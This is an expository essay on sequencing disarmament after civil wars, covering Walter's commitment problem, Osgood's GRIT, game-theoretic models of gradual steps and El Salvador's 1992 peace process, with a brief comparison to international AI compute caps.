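# Sequencing Disarmament to Limit the Window of Vulnerability

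## Why the side that disarms first is exposed

Disarmament, demobilization and reintegration (DDR) is the process by which fighters hand over their weapons, leave their units and return to civilian life at the end of a war. The United Nations has supported it in more than 30 countries over the past 35 years. The first UN mission with a mandate for it went to Central America in 1989, according to ZIF's *Disarmament, Demobilization and Reintegration (DDR)*, an introduction from a German centre for peace operations. Sequencing sets which weapons go first, how many go at a time, and what the other side must have delivered by each stage. It matters because the parties cannot carry out a whole peace agreement at once, so for a time one of them may have surrendered its weapons and received only promises in return.

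### Three steps, and who takes them

The official definitions of disarmament, demobilization and reintegration date from 2005 and appear in the UN Inter-Agency Working Group on DDR's *Briefing Note for Senior Managers on the United Nations Integrated Disarmament, Demobilization* (2019). Disarmament means collecting, recording, controlling and disposing of fighters' weapons, ammunition and explosives, and often those of civilians too. Demobilization is the formal discharge of fighters from their force. It may begin with cantonment, which gathers them in agreed camps where monitors can count and watch them, and it ends with up to a year of help, such as food, clothes, training and an allowance. Reintegration is the slow process of gaining civilian status and a steady income, and it has no fixed end.

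Disarmament takes away an armed group's guns, while demobilization takes away its organization, meaning the chain of command that could call people back. A group that has given up its rifles but still lives in camps under its own officers could fight again if it found new ones. If its members have instead gone home with hidden guns, they could still kill people but would struggle to act as an army.

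Disarmament usually comes first, though the United Nations' technical standard *4.10 Disarmament* (2022) allows for cases in which demobilization and reintegration prepare the way for it. The United Nations' *4.20 Demobilization* says that demobilization normally takes longer than disarmament, but ZIF puts the two together at a few weeks in the typical early programme. Fighters therefore lose their weapons and units quickly but wait longer for whatever is meant to replace them.

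The side that disarms first is usually the rebels. Governments mostly keep their forces armed, as the United Nations' *2.20 The Politics of DDR* acknowledges, and some programmes demobilize only the armed opposition, on the argument that a country needs an army to defend it and uphold the law. UN Peacekeeping likewise describes DDR as work with members of armed groups, some of whom may join the state's uniformed services instead of becoming civilians. There is a good reason for this imbalance, since a state that cannot control the use of force cannot protect its citizens. McFate, in a report for the United States Institute of Peace, says that DDR and reform of the state's own security forces share the purpose of restoring that control. A rebel commander will see it differently, because his opponent keeps its guns, jobs and salaries and he does not. Even the word "disarmament" can suggest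 surrender, so the United Nations lets negotiators use phrases such as "laying down arms" instead.

### Walter's argument

The political scientist Barbara Walter's theory of why civil wars are so hard to settle centers on this exposure. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) reports that between 1940 and 1990, 55 percent of wars between states ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 20 percent of civil wars (eight of forty-one). Walter counted a settlement only if it kept the peace for at least five years. She counted agreements that collapsed sooner, as in Uganda and Chad, as victories for whoever eventually won. By 2019 the United Nations was calling negotiation the most common way for a conflict to end at the national level, so the gap may well be narrower now, but the mechanism she proposed does not depend on the gap's size.

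Walter thought civil-war enemies could often agree on terms but had trouble carrying them out. The parties held formal negotiations in seventeen of the forty-one wars, and in 94 percent of those cases they drafted at least a ceasefire.

When two states settle a war, each can withdraw behind its border and keep its army. Each can also add buffer zones, allies, early-warning systems and ways of checking on the other. If one cheats, the war resumes with the victim roughly where it stood before, or even somewhat better off, since it has had time to rest its troops and restock. Because the possible loss is limited, states will often take the risk of settling.

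Rivals in a civil war must live in one state afterwards, so in Walter's account they cannot keep independent armies. They must also give up the regions and industries they held. A party that complies can no longer defend itself or force the other side to deliver the rest of the bargain, such as cabinet seats, land reform or an election. Robert Mugabe, who led guerrillas against white rule in Rhodesia, was blunt about this loss of leverage in a 1977 interview that Walter quotes. He would rather see the prime minister, Ian Smith, hold every seat in parliament while the guerrillas controlled the army than win a parliamentary majority and leave the army to Smith.

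Political scientists call this a commitment problem: a deal would benefit both sides, but at least one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it once the other has become weaker. A government may fully intend to spare the rebels and share power with them, but its reasons for doing so will shrink as the rebels grow weaker. Both sides can foresee this, so a sincere promise reassures the rebels about as little as a false one would. The government can be afraid too. In Nigeria's civil war, the Ibo side refused a ceasefire because it expected a massacre, while the federal government refused because it expected the secessionist leader, Ojukwu, to use the pause to rearm. *Designing Transitions from Civil War* (Walter 1999) again treats credible commitments as the key to whether factions accept a settlement or go back to fighting.

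Walter doubted that the parties could make disarmament safe by themselves, even if they disarmed slowly and matched each other's steps. At some point on the schedule, a force becomes too weak to defend itself alone, and an opponent who means to attack need only wait for that point. The weaker side, foreseeing this, will either never start or stop at the first sign of trouble. A group may reject even a plan that is 95 percent safe, because the remaining one chance in twenty is of its own destruction. Walter also doubted that a new joint army or police force would reassure anyone much in its first months, since former government and rebel officials with old loyalties would be running it.

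The argument depends on what the disarming side receives before it can no longer defend itself. If it gets nothing durable until then, and must afterwards rely on its rival's goodwill, the argument is hard to refute. The argument is weaker if that side already holds real command posts in the new army, or if foreign troops stand between it and its rival. Walter accepted that foreign troops could help but doubted that command posts would. She proposed a third-party guarantee, a promise by an outside state or organization to protect the parties or punish whichever of them breaks the agreement. Critics have challenged her tests of that remedy, and formal models set out conditions under which small reciprocal steps can work, but neither removes the danger of disarming first.

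### The window of vulnerability

The window of vulnerability begins when a party has given up so much strength that it can no longer defend itself or enforce the deal. It lasts until protection that the rival cannot easily take back has replaced the lost strength, so a signed promise of future protection does not close it.

Suppose that a government has 10,000 soldiers and a rebel movement has 6,000 fighters, and that the army could crush the rebels quickly only if it outnumbered them by more than three to one. This ratio is arbitrary, and real wars are messier. The rebels agree to disarm 1,000 fighters a month. The government agrees to form a mixed army by the end of month 9, with former rebels in half the command posts, so that nobody could easily order it to attack them.

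| End of month | Rebels under arms | Government soldiers | Ratio | Position of the rebels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 1.7 to 1 | Able to defend themselves |
| 2 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 to 1 | Weaker, still able to hold out |
| 3 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 3.3 to 1 | Window opens |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 to 1 | Almost helpless |
| 6 | 0 | 10,000 | none | Disarmament complete |
| 9 | 0 | Mixed army in place | none | Window closes |

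The rebels are exposed for six months, and half of that time falls after they have handed in their last rifle. An official who measured progress by weapons collected would report complete success at month 6, although the rebels would remain exposed for three more months. By then, the government also loses little by delaying. If the mixed army is delayed until month 12, the rebels are exposed for nine months instead of six, and they have nothing left to withhold in protest. The United Nations describes a real version of this problem, in which pressure to reach the final security arrangements quickly can push DDR ahead of the political and economic reforms it needs to succeed.

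### Why fear alone can end a deal

A default is a failure to carry out an agreed step, whether by refusal, delay or secret cheating. These can be very hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose that in month 3 only 600 of the 1,000 rebels due at the camp turn up. The army can see that 400 fighters are missing, but not why. A river may have flooded the road, a local commander may have stopped taking orders, or the leadership may have taken fright on noticing that it is about to cross the three-to-one line. The missing 400 could also be the core of a force that will attack the capital in the spring.

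The behaviour of parties in DDR programmes adds to the ambiguity. The United Nations reports that parties commonly hold back fighters and arms until they trust the process more, and that they also exaggerate their numbers during talks to strengthen their negotiating position. A movement that claimed 6,000 fighters but had only 5,000 will finish 1,000 short, and it will look exactly like a movement hiding 1,000 fighters. Some groups discharge their wounded, veterans and child soldiers first, which can be a real signal of goodwill but can also leave a smaller force that fights better.

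The government, worried about the missing 400, suspends work on the mixed army. The rebels then worry that the government is defaulting, and keep the next 1,000 fighters at home. Neither side planned an attack, but each has given the other the evidence it feared. Waiting for better information is also risky, because a party may pass its own threshold while it waits and the schedule continues. The nervousness over small violations that Walter described can therefore be reasonable. She also found that demands to disarm tended to increase fear, since each side knew that the other could hide weapons or buy new ones. Letting each side keep some weapons where the other could see them was more reassuring.

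*The UN Approach to DDR* lists trust in the peace process and a minimum guarantee of security among the preconditions for a workable DDR programme. Yet the early stages of disarmament have to produce much of the trust that the later ones need, and no schedule fully avoids this circularity.

### What a designer can change

The most obvious change is to the order of steps. If the government in the invented case formed the mixed army in month 2, the rebels would have their protection before they needed it. But the government would then be letting thousands of armed former enemies into its command structure, so part of the exposure would shift to the government.

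Disarming in smaller stages can also shorten the window and limit the harm from a single broken promise. At 500 fighters a month, the ratio passes three to one in month 6 instead of month 3, so if the mixed army still arrives in month 9, the window lasts three months instead of six.

Another choice is whether both sides move at once. Mediators may have the government confine as many soldiers to barracks as the rebels send to camps, which the United Nations presents as a way to make the process fairer. In the example, matching numbers would only delay the window by two months. The army would have 7,000 soldiers available against 3,000 rebels in month 3, but 5,000 against 1,000 in month 5. To keep the balance steady, the government would have to confine the same proportion of its force as the rebels do, or about 1,670 soldiers for every 1,000 rebels, and it may find it harder to persuade its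 generals to accept that.

Reversibility is how quickly and easily a party can undo a step. Locking rifles in a store, for example, is more reversible than melting them down. A frightened party will want its steps to stay reversible for as long as possible, because that shortens the time it is helpless. But reversibility also helps a party that plans to cheat. The United Nations raises this problem about arrangements that keep demobilizing units under their old commanders, since those units can also remobilize.

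Verification means collecting and assessing evidence that a party is doing what it agreed to do. It helps to distinguish an honest delay, such as one caused by a flooded road, from cheating, such as hiding a battalion. It has to become more exact as forces shrink. Suppose both sides cut in equal proportions, but the government has concealed 2,000 extra soldiers. At the start, these soldiers raise its advantage from 1.7:1 to 2:1, which changes little. By month 5, when 1,000 rebels face about 1,670 declared soldiers, the same 2,000 raise the advantage to roughly 3.7:1, which puts the rebels in danger.

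Unlike the other measures, outside protection can cover the disarmed side while its rival has yet to keep its promises. The United Nations, for instance, recommends placing demobilization sites inside the area that each faction controls and having neutral forces secure them. How well this protects the disarmed side depends on whether the outsiders would fight and whether they stay until the window of vulnerability has closed.

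Two states that agreed to cut the computing power they use to train and run AI systems (compute) would also have to decide who moves first. A state that switched off data centres while its rival kept training might face a system it could not match, and the rival would then have little reason to make its own cuts. From abroad, it would be hard to tell whether a late shutdown was due to slow engineers or a government hiding chips. But the two states would not have to merge, so each would keep its borders, army and allies, and, under a cap that stopped short of a ban, some of its compute. Walter observes that even the force reductions in international peace treaties do not leave states defenceless. A compute agreement is closer in this respect to arms control than to a civil-war settlement, because a state whose rival cheats falls behind but may be able to catch up. The comparison would fail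 if a lead in AI let one state disable the other's defences before the other caught up. There would then be a threshold of the kind Walter feared, and the trailing state's safety would depend on how early it could detect the breach and act.

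## When small reciprocal steps make disarmament safe

Walter's doubt about matched steps is about the moment when a force becomes too weak to defend itself. Until then, a party can give something up, see how its rival responds and still change its mind. The American psychologist Charles Osgood based a strategy on this early period. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he called the strategy graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT.

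### Osgood's rules

Osgood saw the arms race as a spiral in which each threat provoked an equal one, and he thought it could be reversed. *Unilateral Initiatives* (Horowitz 1965) opens with a passage making a similar point, that the two superpowers had built up their missiles through one unilateral step after another, without any agreement to do so. Under Osgood's plan, GRIT, one side moves first but goes much further only if the other responds. This puts the plan somewhere between unilateral disarmament, which Erich Fromm argued for in the arms-control issue of the journal *Daedalus* (1960), and the reciprocal measures that the economist Thomas Schelling wrote about in the same issue.

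A state that follows GRIT first declares that it intends to reduce tension through a series of steps. Before each step, it announces what it will do and when, and explains how the step fits the plan. It invites its rival to respond in any form, but carries out the step on schedule whether or not the rival does, and follows it with a few more small ones. The rival must be able to verify each step for itself.

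Osgood advised against demanding a response because two suspicious governments that each offer to move only if the other does can wait forever. A government that says it will withdraw a brigade on 1 March, and then does so, gives its rival some reason to believe its announcements. Because it made no demand, the rival can also respond without seeming to give in.

Osgood's other rules limit the risk. The state always keeps its ability to retaliate, which for Osgood meant its nuclear deterrent and enough conventional force to meet an ordinary attack. If the rival takes advantage of a step, the state pushes back just hard enough to restore the previous position, then resumes its steps. It makes its next step larger if the rival has reciprocated and keeps it small if not. It also varies the type and location of its steps, because five withdrawals in a row from one border could seriously weaken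 its defenses there.

The retaliation rule is easy for a nuclear power to keep and very hard for a rebel army. In the invented case of 6,000 rebels facing 10,000 soldiers, the rebels could follow GRIT for about two months before the next step left them unable to defend themselves. People still propose the method for ongoing wars, as an opinion piece on Common Dreams (2022) did for Ukraine, but anyone proposing it has to specify what each army would keep.

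### What happened when people tried it

Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, tested parts of GRIT with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player always does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In Lindskold and Finch (1981), *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, 48 subjects played 30 rounds against a simulated opponent that cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and always in the last ten. After round ten, some subjects received a handwritten note offering to cooperate if they did too, some received a note promising to cooperate unconditionally, and the rest received nothing. Comparing the two notes tests Osgood's oddest rule for GRIT, that the promise should be unconditional, against ordinary bargaining.

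In another of Lindskold's experiments, 96 subjects faced a similar opponent, which in the middle ten rounds either kept cooperating half the time or announced a conciliatory strategy and followed it, with some retaliation. The results supported Lindskold's prediction that the conciliatory strategy would produce more cooperation whether the subject chose first, second or at the same time. The result for subjects who chose second is the most informative, because they could exploit the opponent without risk once they had seen it cooperate. However, subjects in these games risked only a poor score. The results give some reason to think that people respond well to announced goodwill, but very little reason to think that a general would risk his army on it.

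The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought President Kennedy had in effect run the experiment in the real world. "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967) starts with Kennedy's speech at American University in June 1963, which called for a new attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would hold no more nuclear tests in the atmosphere as long as other states did the same. The Soviet press printed the speech, and the authorities stopped jamming the Voice of America. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed the speech and said his country would stop building strategic bombers. Within ten days of the speech, the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. A sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union followed in the autumn.

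Then the process slowed. Etzioni attributed this to its success: the administration worried that public hopes were running ahead of its plans, West Germany objected more and more bitterly, and an election year was approaching. If he was right, GRIT may be more likely to fail because of domestic politics and allies than because of how the rival responds.

But other things had changed by the summer of 1963. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier. Diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, both powers had recently finished large series of atmospheric tests, and Moscow was quarrelling openly with Beijing. Kennedy therefore risked little with his pledge, and Khrushchev had his own reasons to want a treaty. The treaty also did not ban underground tests, which both countries continued. Jeffrey Sachs, in *To Move the World*, gives Kennedy more of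 the credit and describes a president who had at last found a way around his generals, allies and critics in Congress. The New Republic's *JFK Retrospectives Misunderstood Kennedy's psychological inconsistency* places Sachs among the writers who have tried to give Kennedy's story a clearer shape. The same caution applies to Etzioni, who interpreted a single case after the event.

The cuts of 1991 were far larger. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical ones off its ships. According to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*, only two of his proposals required the Soviet Union to reciprocate, one for a dialogue and one for the formal agreement that became START II. Bush telephoned Mikhail Gorbachev only hours before the speech, which left no time to bargain.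 Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar cuts, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and somewhat extended them for Russia in January 1992. NTI, an American nuclear-risk organization, calls these the deepest reductions in nuclear arsenals to date, with perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons withdrawn from service.

The sequence here closely resembles GRIT, apart from the short notice. The motives are less clear. After the failed coup against Gorbachev in August, Washington feared that the Soviet Union would lose track of its smaller weapons as it fell apart, and wanted them moved back to a few guarded places. The Warsaw Pact had also dissolved that July, so many short-range weapons in Europe no longer had targets, and both governments may have been glad to get rid of them. Each also kept thousands of long-range warheads, so neither opened a window of vulnerability by going first. The pledges were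 politically but not legally binding and included no verification, which, as NTI notes, makes it difficult to establish whether the two states complied or whether the cuts will last.

### Splitting a promise, and what each piece reveals

Schelling had already given a simpler reason for small steps in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose two people each promise to give a large sum to charity if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money. If they split the sums into many small gifts and take turns, neither ever risks more than one gift, and each has a reason to continue because the other's next gift depends on it. Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001) studied this idea in the laboratory in *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*. They reasoned that people who can commit a little at a time need not fear contributing much more than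 everyone else.

Schelling's two donors might both be honest and merely cautious, but enemies must consider that the other side may always have meant to cheat. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson studied partners who do not know each other's intentions. They jointly choose how much is at stake, and each then decides whether to cooperate or betray. In the best equilibria (sets of strategies that neither partner gains by abandoning), the partners generally start with small stakes and raise them over time, and they quickly reveal whether they are trustworthy. Two trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are at the start.

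An invented example shows why that last result holds. Rebels think there is a 90 percent chance that the government will cheat. They would lose 100 if betrayed at full stakes, and lasting peace would be worth 50 to them. Nobody would accept that bet all at once. But the rebels should accept a trial at one percent of full stakes, because their expected loss is only 0.9 and they have a one-in-ten chance of opening the way to a peace worth 50.

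However, a cheat may wait for the stakes to rise before betraying. If the gain from betrayal is proportional to the stakes, and a gain next period is worth 0.9 of the same gain today, a cheat will wait whenever the stakes grow by more than about 11 percent a period. The honest side then learns nothing until the stakes are high. Slower growth exposes impatient cheats early but makes the process longer. Partners who can revise the plan as they learn about each other may also depart from the best schedule. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson 1999) found that, under a strong test of whether a plan survives such revision, the plan selected still starts small. Watson's later work contrasts this outcome with the best equilibria, which sort partners quickly.

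Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who studied how states come to trust each other, emphasized how much a government gives up by taking a step. An honest government that wants peace and a hostile one that wants its rival to relax can both make a friendly speech, so the rival learns nothing from it. The rival learns something from a step that only the honest government would be willing to take. Suppose the honest government expects to gain 50 from peace, and the hostile one expects to gain 30 by winning its rival's trust and then exploiting it. Both would take a step that sacrificed 20, and neither would take one that sacrificed 60, but only the honest government would take one that sacrificed 40. Kydd used this reasoning to explain the end of the Cold War. Western leaders came to trust Gorbachev, he argued, after moves such as the withdrawal from Afghanistan and deep cuts to Soviet conventional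 forces, which an expansionist leader would have been reluctant to make.

Osgood's approach has a problem because the steps that are safe enough to take without a reply may also be ones a hostile state would happily take, so they may not show peaceful intent. Kennedy's test pledge has this problem. In a civil war the difficulty falls mostly on the rebels, who can give up less as a signal before they can no longer defend themselves. An army of 10,000 can confine 2,000 soldiers to barracks and remain secure, so the government is usually better able to make the first substantial concession.

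### Steps that nobody can take back

Neither Watson's nor Kydd's argument depends on destroyed weapons staying destroyed. In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (2002) examined what happens if each party can never reduce its cooperation. They gave disarmament as an example because complex weapons can be hard to rebuild, and credited Schelling as perhaps the first to see that irreversibility leads to gradual steps.

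A party can punish a default by taking back what it has given if the steps are reversible, but if they are permanent, it can only refuse to give more. If both sides disarmed completely on the first day, they would have nothing left to refuse each other, so each would be tempted to keep some of its weapons. The process therefore always needs some steps still to come.

In their model, c(t) is the level of disarmament that both sides should have reached by period t. A party's payoff in each period, π(own level, rival's level), falls as it disarms and rises as its rival does. The discount factor d is what one unit of benefit next period is worth today. A party that skips step t stays at its old level while its rival moves up, after which both stop for good. Skipping does not pay if:

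π(c(t−1), c(t)) / (1 − d) ≤ π(c(t), c(t)) + d·π(c(t+1), c(t+1)) + d²·π(c(t+2), c(t+2)) + …

The left side is the value of cheating once and then standing still forever. The right side is the value of carrying on.

Lockwood and Thomas studied a case where each party's payoff is its rival's level of disarmament minus half the square of its own. Both would do best at level 1. With d at 0.8, the most ambitious path that neither wants to abandon starts with a jump to 0.4. Their equation then gives levels of 0.50, 0.56, 0.59 and 0.62, approaching 0.8 but never reaching it. The first step therefore accounts for half of the total disarmament. The path stays below level 1 because, close to full disarmament, a further joint cut leaves the parties almost no better off, while each could still avoid the whole loss from its own cut by skipping it.

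The result changes if losses and gains rise linearly up to full disarmament. If a party loses 1 for each unit it gives up and gains 2 for each unit its rival gives up, the parties can approach full disarmament when d is above 0.5 but cannot disarm at all otherwise. At d = 0.9, the first step covers 44 percent of the total, the second 25 percent and the third 14 percent.

The steps in Lockwood and Thomas's model shrink, whereas Osgood's and Watson's grow. Watson's partners do not know whom they are dealing with, so a small first step limits the loss if the other side cheats. Lockwood and Thomas's parties know each other's interests but keep to the agreement only to secure the cuts still to come, so the steps must shrink as fewer cuts remain. Real enemies face both problems, so a sensible schedule might begin with small trial cuts, move on to the largest once those have gone well, and finish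 slowly with smaller ones.

Lockwood and Thomas also found that a little reversibility helps. It makes cheating more profitable, since a cheat can rearm instead of just halting its disarmament, but it also lets the victim rearm, and in their model the second effect is stronger. That supports a frightened party's wish to keep its rifles in a locked store, at least for a while, instead of melting them down. Who moves first matters less, since taking turns gives nearly the same result as moving together when the parties are patient enough.

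All this holds only if both parties survive. The two sides in the model are identical, and the worst a defaulter can do is stop cooperating. Disarming rebels fear that the other side will attack and defeat them for good, which cannot happen in the model.

### How many stages are enough

An invented condition, simpler than any of these models, shows how the size of a stage matters. Suppose that a party could gain G by letting its rival carry out the whole reduction while withholding its own. Continued cooperation is worth V to it next period, and d is again the discount factor. If the parties divide the reduction into n equal stages and respond at once to any default, a party that cheats gains only one stage's worth, G/n, and loses dV. It has no reason to cheat as long as:

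G/n ≤ dV

If G is 60, V is 10 and d is 0.9, cooperation is worth 9 today. If the parties disarm in a single stage, cheating gains 60 and the deal fails. With six stages, cheating at any one of them gains 10, which is still slightly more than cooperation is worth. With seven, it gains about 8.6, so both parties do better by continuing to disarm.

If peace is worth twice as much to each side, four stages are enough. If the parties are so unsure of the future that d falls to 0.5, they need twelve. If detection is so slow that a party can skip two stages before anyone notices, that party gains 120/n and loses only 0.81 × 10, or 8.1, so 15 stages are needed. Extra stages help little if inspectors cannot keep up with them. The same calculation would apply to a staged cap on AI computing power, with G depending on how far a cheat could pull ahead before its rival found out.

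The condition optimistically treats V as fixed. Trade, foreign aid and an end to the killing may well be worth as much in the seventh stage as in the first. But if the only reward for continuing is the rival's next cut, smaller steps shrink the reward along with the temptation, and disarmament becomes no safer. Negotiated schedules that match each handover to a concession therefore need to include something of lasting value.

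Early steps can sometimes reduce the temptation to cheat later. Governments can always reverse tariff cuts, but Lockwood and Thomas mention theories in which workers leave a protected industry after a cut and some lose the skills they would need to go back. The government then has less to gain by restoring the tariff. Something similar may happen to an army whose soldiers have found civilian jobs, although finding those jobs takes much longer than handing in weapons.

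### Where smaller stages stop helping

Stage seven is the last, so if nothing of value continues after it, V is zero and even a gain of 8.6 is worth taking. Both parties can foresee this, so neither expects the other to complete stage seven. Stage six then becomes the last stage, and the same reasoning applies to it and to every stage before it. Lockwood and Thomas describe this unravelling in a model of two people paying for a public project. If the model has a known final period and no bonus for finishing, neither person contributes in that period, and so neither contributes earlier.

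To prevent this in the invented case, the party must receive a benefit worth at least 9.5 in the period after the last stage, and must lose it if it defaults. The benefit could be a pension, continuing aid or seats in a coalition. A prize for completing the process helps only if each party's own final step determines whether it gets the prize. Lockwood and Thomas give an example in which each side receives a large jump in benefits when its rival finishes disarming. Neither side ever finishes, however patient they are, because a party gains nothing extra from its own last step. If the parties are almost perfectly patient, each gets an average payoff of 0.5, compared with 1.5 under full disarmament.

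Many civil-war settlements fail the condition in another way, because only the rebels disarm. When both sides cut in proportion, the balance stays roughly the same after each stage, and a side that defaults gains only one stage's advantage. If only the rebels cut, the government's advantage accumulates, and its gain from attacking after stage k is G × k/n. The table uses the same numbers, with cooperation worth 9 to the government at every stage. The last column shows a force whose defence holds until stage five and then collapses.

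| After stage | Gain from default if both sides disarm | Gain from attack if one side disarms | Gain from attack if defence collapses at stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 17.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 25.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 8.6 | 34.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 42.9 | 60 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 51.4 | 60 |
| 7 | 8.6 | 60.0 | 60 |

If only the rebels disarm, an attack becomes worthwhile for the government after stage two. With seventy stages, the government would hold off through the tenth and attack after the eleventh, which is almost the same point in the process, because the rebels would then have given up more than 15 percent of their protection. V would have to be about 67 instead of 10 for the government to hold off until the end. Smaller stages would help somewhat by giving the rebels more chances to stop before the danger point, but stopping there would not achieve disarmament.

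The threshold in the last column recreates Walter's problem. Even if the parties split stage five into a hundred smaller steps, one of those steps would still take the force across the threshold, and the government's gain from attacking would jump from nothing to 60. If both sides cut their forces in equal proportion, they can stay away from such a threshold until their forces are very small.

The political scientist Robert Powell found a more general version of this problem. In "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006), he showed that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war even between parties that have full information and would both prefer a peaceful division. The side that is about to become weaker can fight now, while its chances are good. Its rival would like to prevent this by making concessions, but it can concede only a limited amount at once and has no reason to keep a generous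 promise after the shift.

Suppose a country yields 10 a year. With d at 0.9, all its income from now on is worth 100. The rebels have an even chance of winning a war that would give the victor everything and cost each side 5, so fighting now is worth 45 to them. If they disarm quickly, their chance of winning next year will be 20 percent, and the government will then need to offer them only 15. The most they can get by disarming is all of this year's income, 10, plus 0.9 × 15, or 23.5 in total. That is less than 45, so they will fight, even though war destroys value that the two sides could have shared.

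If the rebels' chance falls only to 47 percent, next year's offer must be worth 42. This year's income plus 0.9 × 42 comes to 47.8, which is enough for them to accept. The break-even point is a fall of about six percentage points in the first year. Within that limit, the government can pay for each loss of strength as it happens, so the rebels do not have to rely on its gratitude later.

Slow schedules work in Powell's setting because they keep each loss of power small enough to compensate. This requires power to decline smoothly as the rebels give up weapons. If the handover that gives the government more than a three-to-one advantage also cuts the rebels' chance of winning from 40 percent to 10, a year's income cannot make up for the loss, and a longer timetable would not break it into smaller losses.

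## Matching each handover of weapons to a concession by the other side

The rebels in Powell's model could accept a gradual loss of strength if the government gave them something in return for each loss as it happened. Peace negotiators try to arrange this by pairing every handover of weapons with a concession due at about the same time. If the other side doesn't make the concession, the disarming side keeps its remaining weapons and can bargain with them.

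### What the parties have to agree on

The parties first need a baseline count, because nobody can tell whether a movement has handed in a fifth of its rifles without knowing how many it had. In El Salvador in 1992, the army and the rebels each gave UN observers lists of their troops and weapons. The observers repeatedly doubted the rebels' list, and the army's arrived late, according to *Disarmament* in the Peace Accords Matrix, a University of Notre Dame database on how parties carry out peace agreements. The 2005 agreement for the Indonesian province of Aceh instead required the rebels to hand in 840 weapons. A fixed number avoids an argument over the inventory, but a movement with 1,500 guns could meet that target and hide the rest.

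Pairing the obligations is hard because they take different amounts of time. Fighters can hand in their rifles in an afternoon, but a government needs months to train a police force or survey farmland, so it has to start much earlier for both sides to finish together. Some concessions are also easy to undo, since soldiers who have left a province can return.

Someone must then certify that each stage is complete, and the parties need a rule for late stages. Under strict linkage, a side need not take its next step until the other has finished its previous one. Under a fixed calendar, each side must take its steps on the agreed dates, whatever the other does. The parties can also let the certifier move both sides' dates together.

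Strict linkage becomes more fragile as the list of obligations grows. Suppose the parties have a 95 percent chance of meeting each obligation on time, and delays are independent. With five obligations, the chance that nothing is late is 77 percent, but with 20 it is 36 percent. Even two honest parties should therefore expect a long agreement to stop at least once, so how they restart it matters a lot.

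### El Salvador, 1992

The Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN), an alliance of five left-wing guerrilla groups, fought El Salvador's government for 12 years. The two sides signed a final peace agreement at Chapultepec Castle in Mexico City on 16 January 1992. The United Nations' *Americas*, an official account of that year, describes interlocking steps, scheduled between 1 February and 31 October, for ending the armed conflict. The FMLN's fighters would gather at 15 sites and return to civilian life in five equal groups. Over the same months, the government would transfer land to them, legalize the FMLN as a political party, purge and shrink the army, and replace the old police. The UN observer mission, ONUSAL, would verify both sides' compliance and decide any changes to the timetable after consulting them.

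Of all the parts of the bargain, the new police force would protect former rebels most directly. Refworld's chronology *El Salvador* lists the force's planned members as 20 percent former FMLN fighters, 20 percent former members of the old National Police and 60 percent civilians who had not fought. A separate commission reviewed the army's officers and, in September, reportedly named seven generals and 90 others for dismissal or transfer.

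Almost every important date slipped.

| Commitment | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Government opens the police academy | 1 May 1992 | Opened around 1 September 1992 |
| First fifth of the FMLN demobilizes | 1 May 1992 | 30 June 1992 |
| Government provides land in the former conflict zones | End of July 1992 | Fewer than 10 percent of those eligible had titles by November 1993 |
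| Government carries out the army purge | 13 October 1992 | UN confirmed it in July 1993 |
| New police begin to deploy | 28 October 1992 | March 1993 |
| FMLN finishes demobilizing | 31 October 1992 | 15 December 1992 |
| Last FMLN weapons destroyed | 31 October 1992 | 18 August 1993 |

In the spring, the army missed its deadline for withdrawing to agreed locations, and two forces the government had promised to abolish, the Treasury Police and the National Guard, stayed in their barracks. Peace Accords Matrix's *Demobilization* describes how the FMLN responded by refusing to finish gathering its own fighters. The government thought it had complied by moving many men from the two forces into the army and the National Police, but ONUSAL considered the transfers contrary to the spirit of the agreement. The parties had also never defined the "conflict zones" in which they were to settle land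 claims. In mid-June they accepted new dates, and the first fifth of the FMLN's fighters left the camps on June 30.

Envío's *More Stops and Starts* (1992), an article in a Central American magazine, reported that the government had given those fighters identity papers but no land, farm credit or scholarships, and that many had gone back to the camps. This did not encourage the remaining fighters. The second group missed its date of 31 July. ONUSAL and the parties revised the timetable again on 19 August, and that group left on 24 September. By the beginning of October, 40 percent of the FMLN had demobilized, but Envío noted that not one former fighter had a land title.

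On 30 September, the FMLN told the United Nations that it would demobilize no more fighters until it had new dates for the land transfers and other overdue commitments. The UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, offered a compromise on land on 13 October, and both sides accepted it within three days. On 23 October, he proposed moving the end of demobilization to 15 December. In his letter to the FMLN, which the Salvadoran journal *Estudios Centroamericanos* printed under the heading *Documentación* (1992), he wrote that demobilizing thousands of people at 15 places in so short a time was impractical. He added that the original calendar had synchronized the fighters' return to civilian life with government measures on land, politics and the police, and that he could not ignore the government's serious delays on measures due before the FMLN dismantled its army.

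The new schedule paired the steps closely. The third group of fighters, a fifth of the total, would demobilize by 31 October, when the first land transfers were also due to begin. The fourth group would follow by 20 November and the last by 15 December, the new deadline for the army purge. The government would disband the Atlacatl battalion, the army unit responsible for the massacre at El Mozote, by 8 December. Boutros-Ghali added that he would have to assure the Security Council that there would be no more delays.

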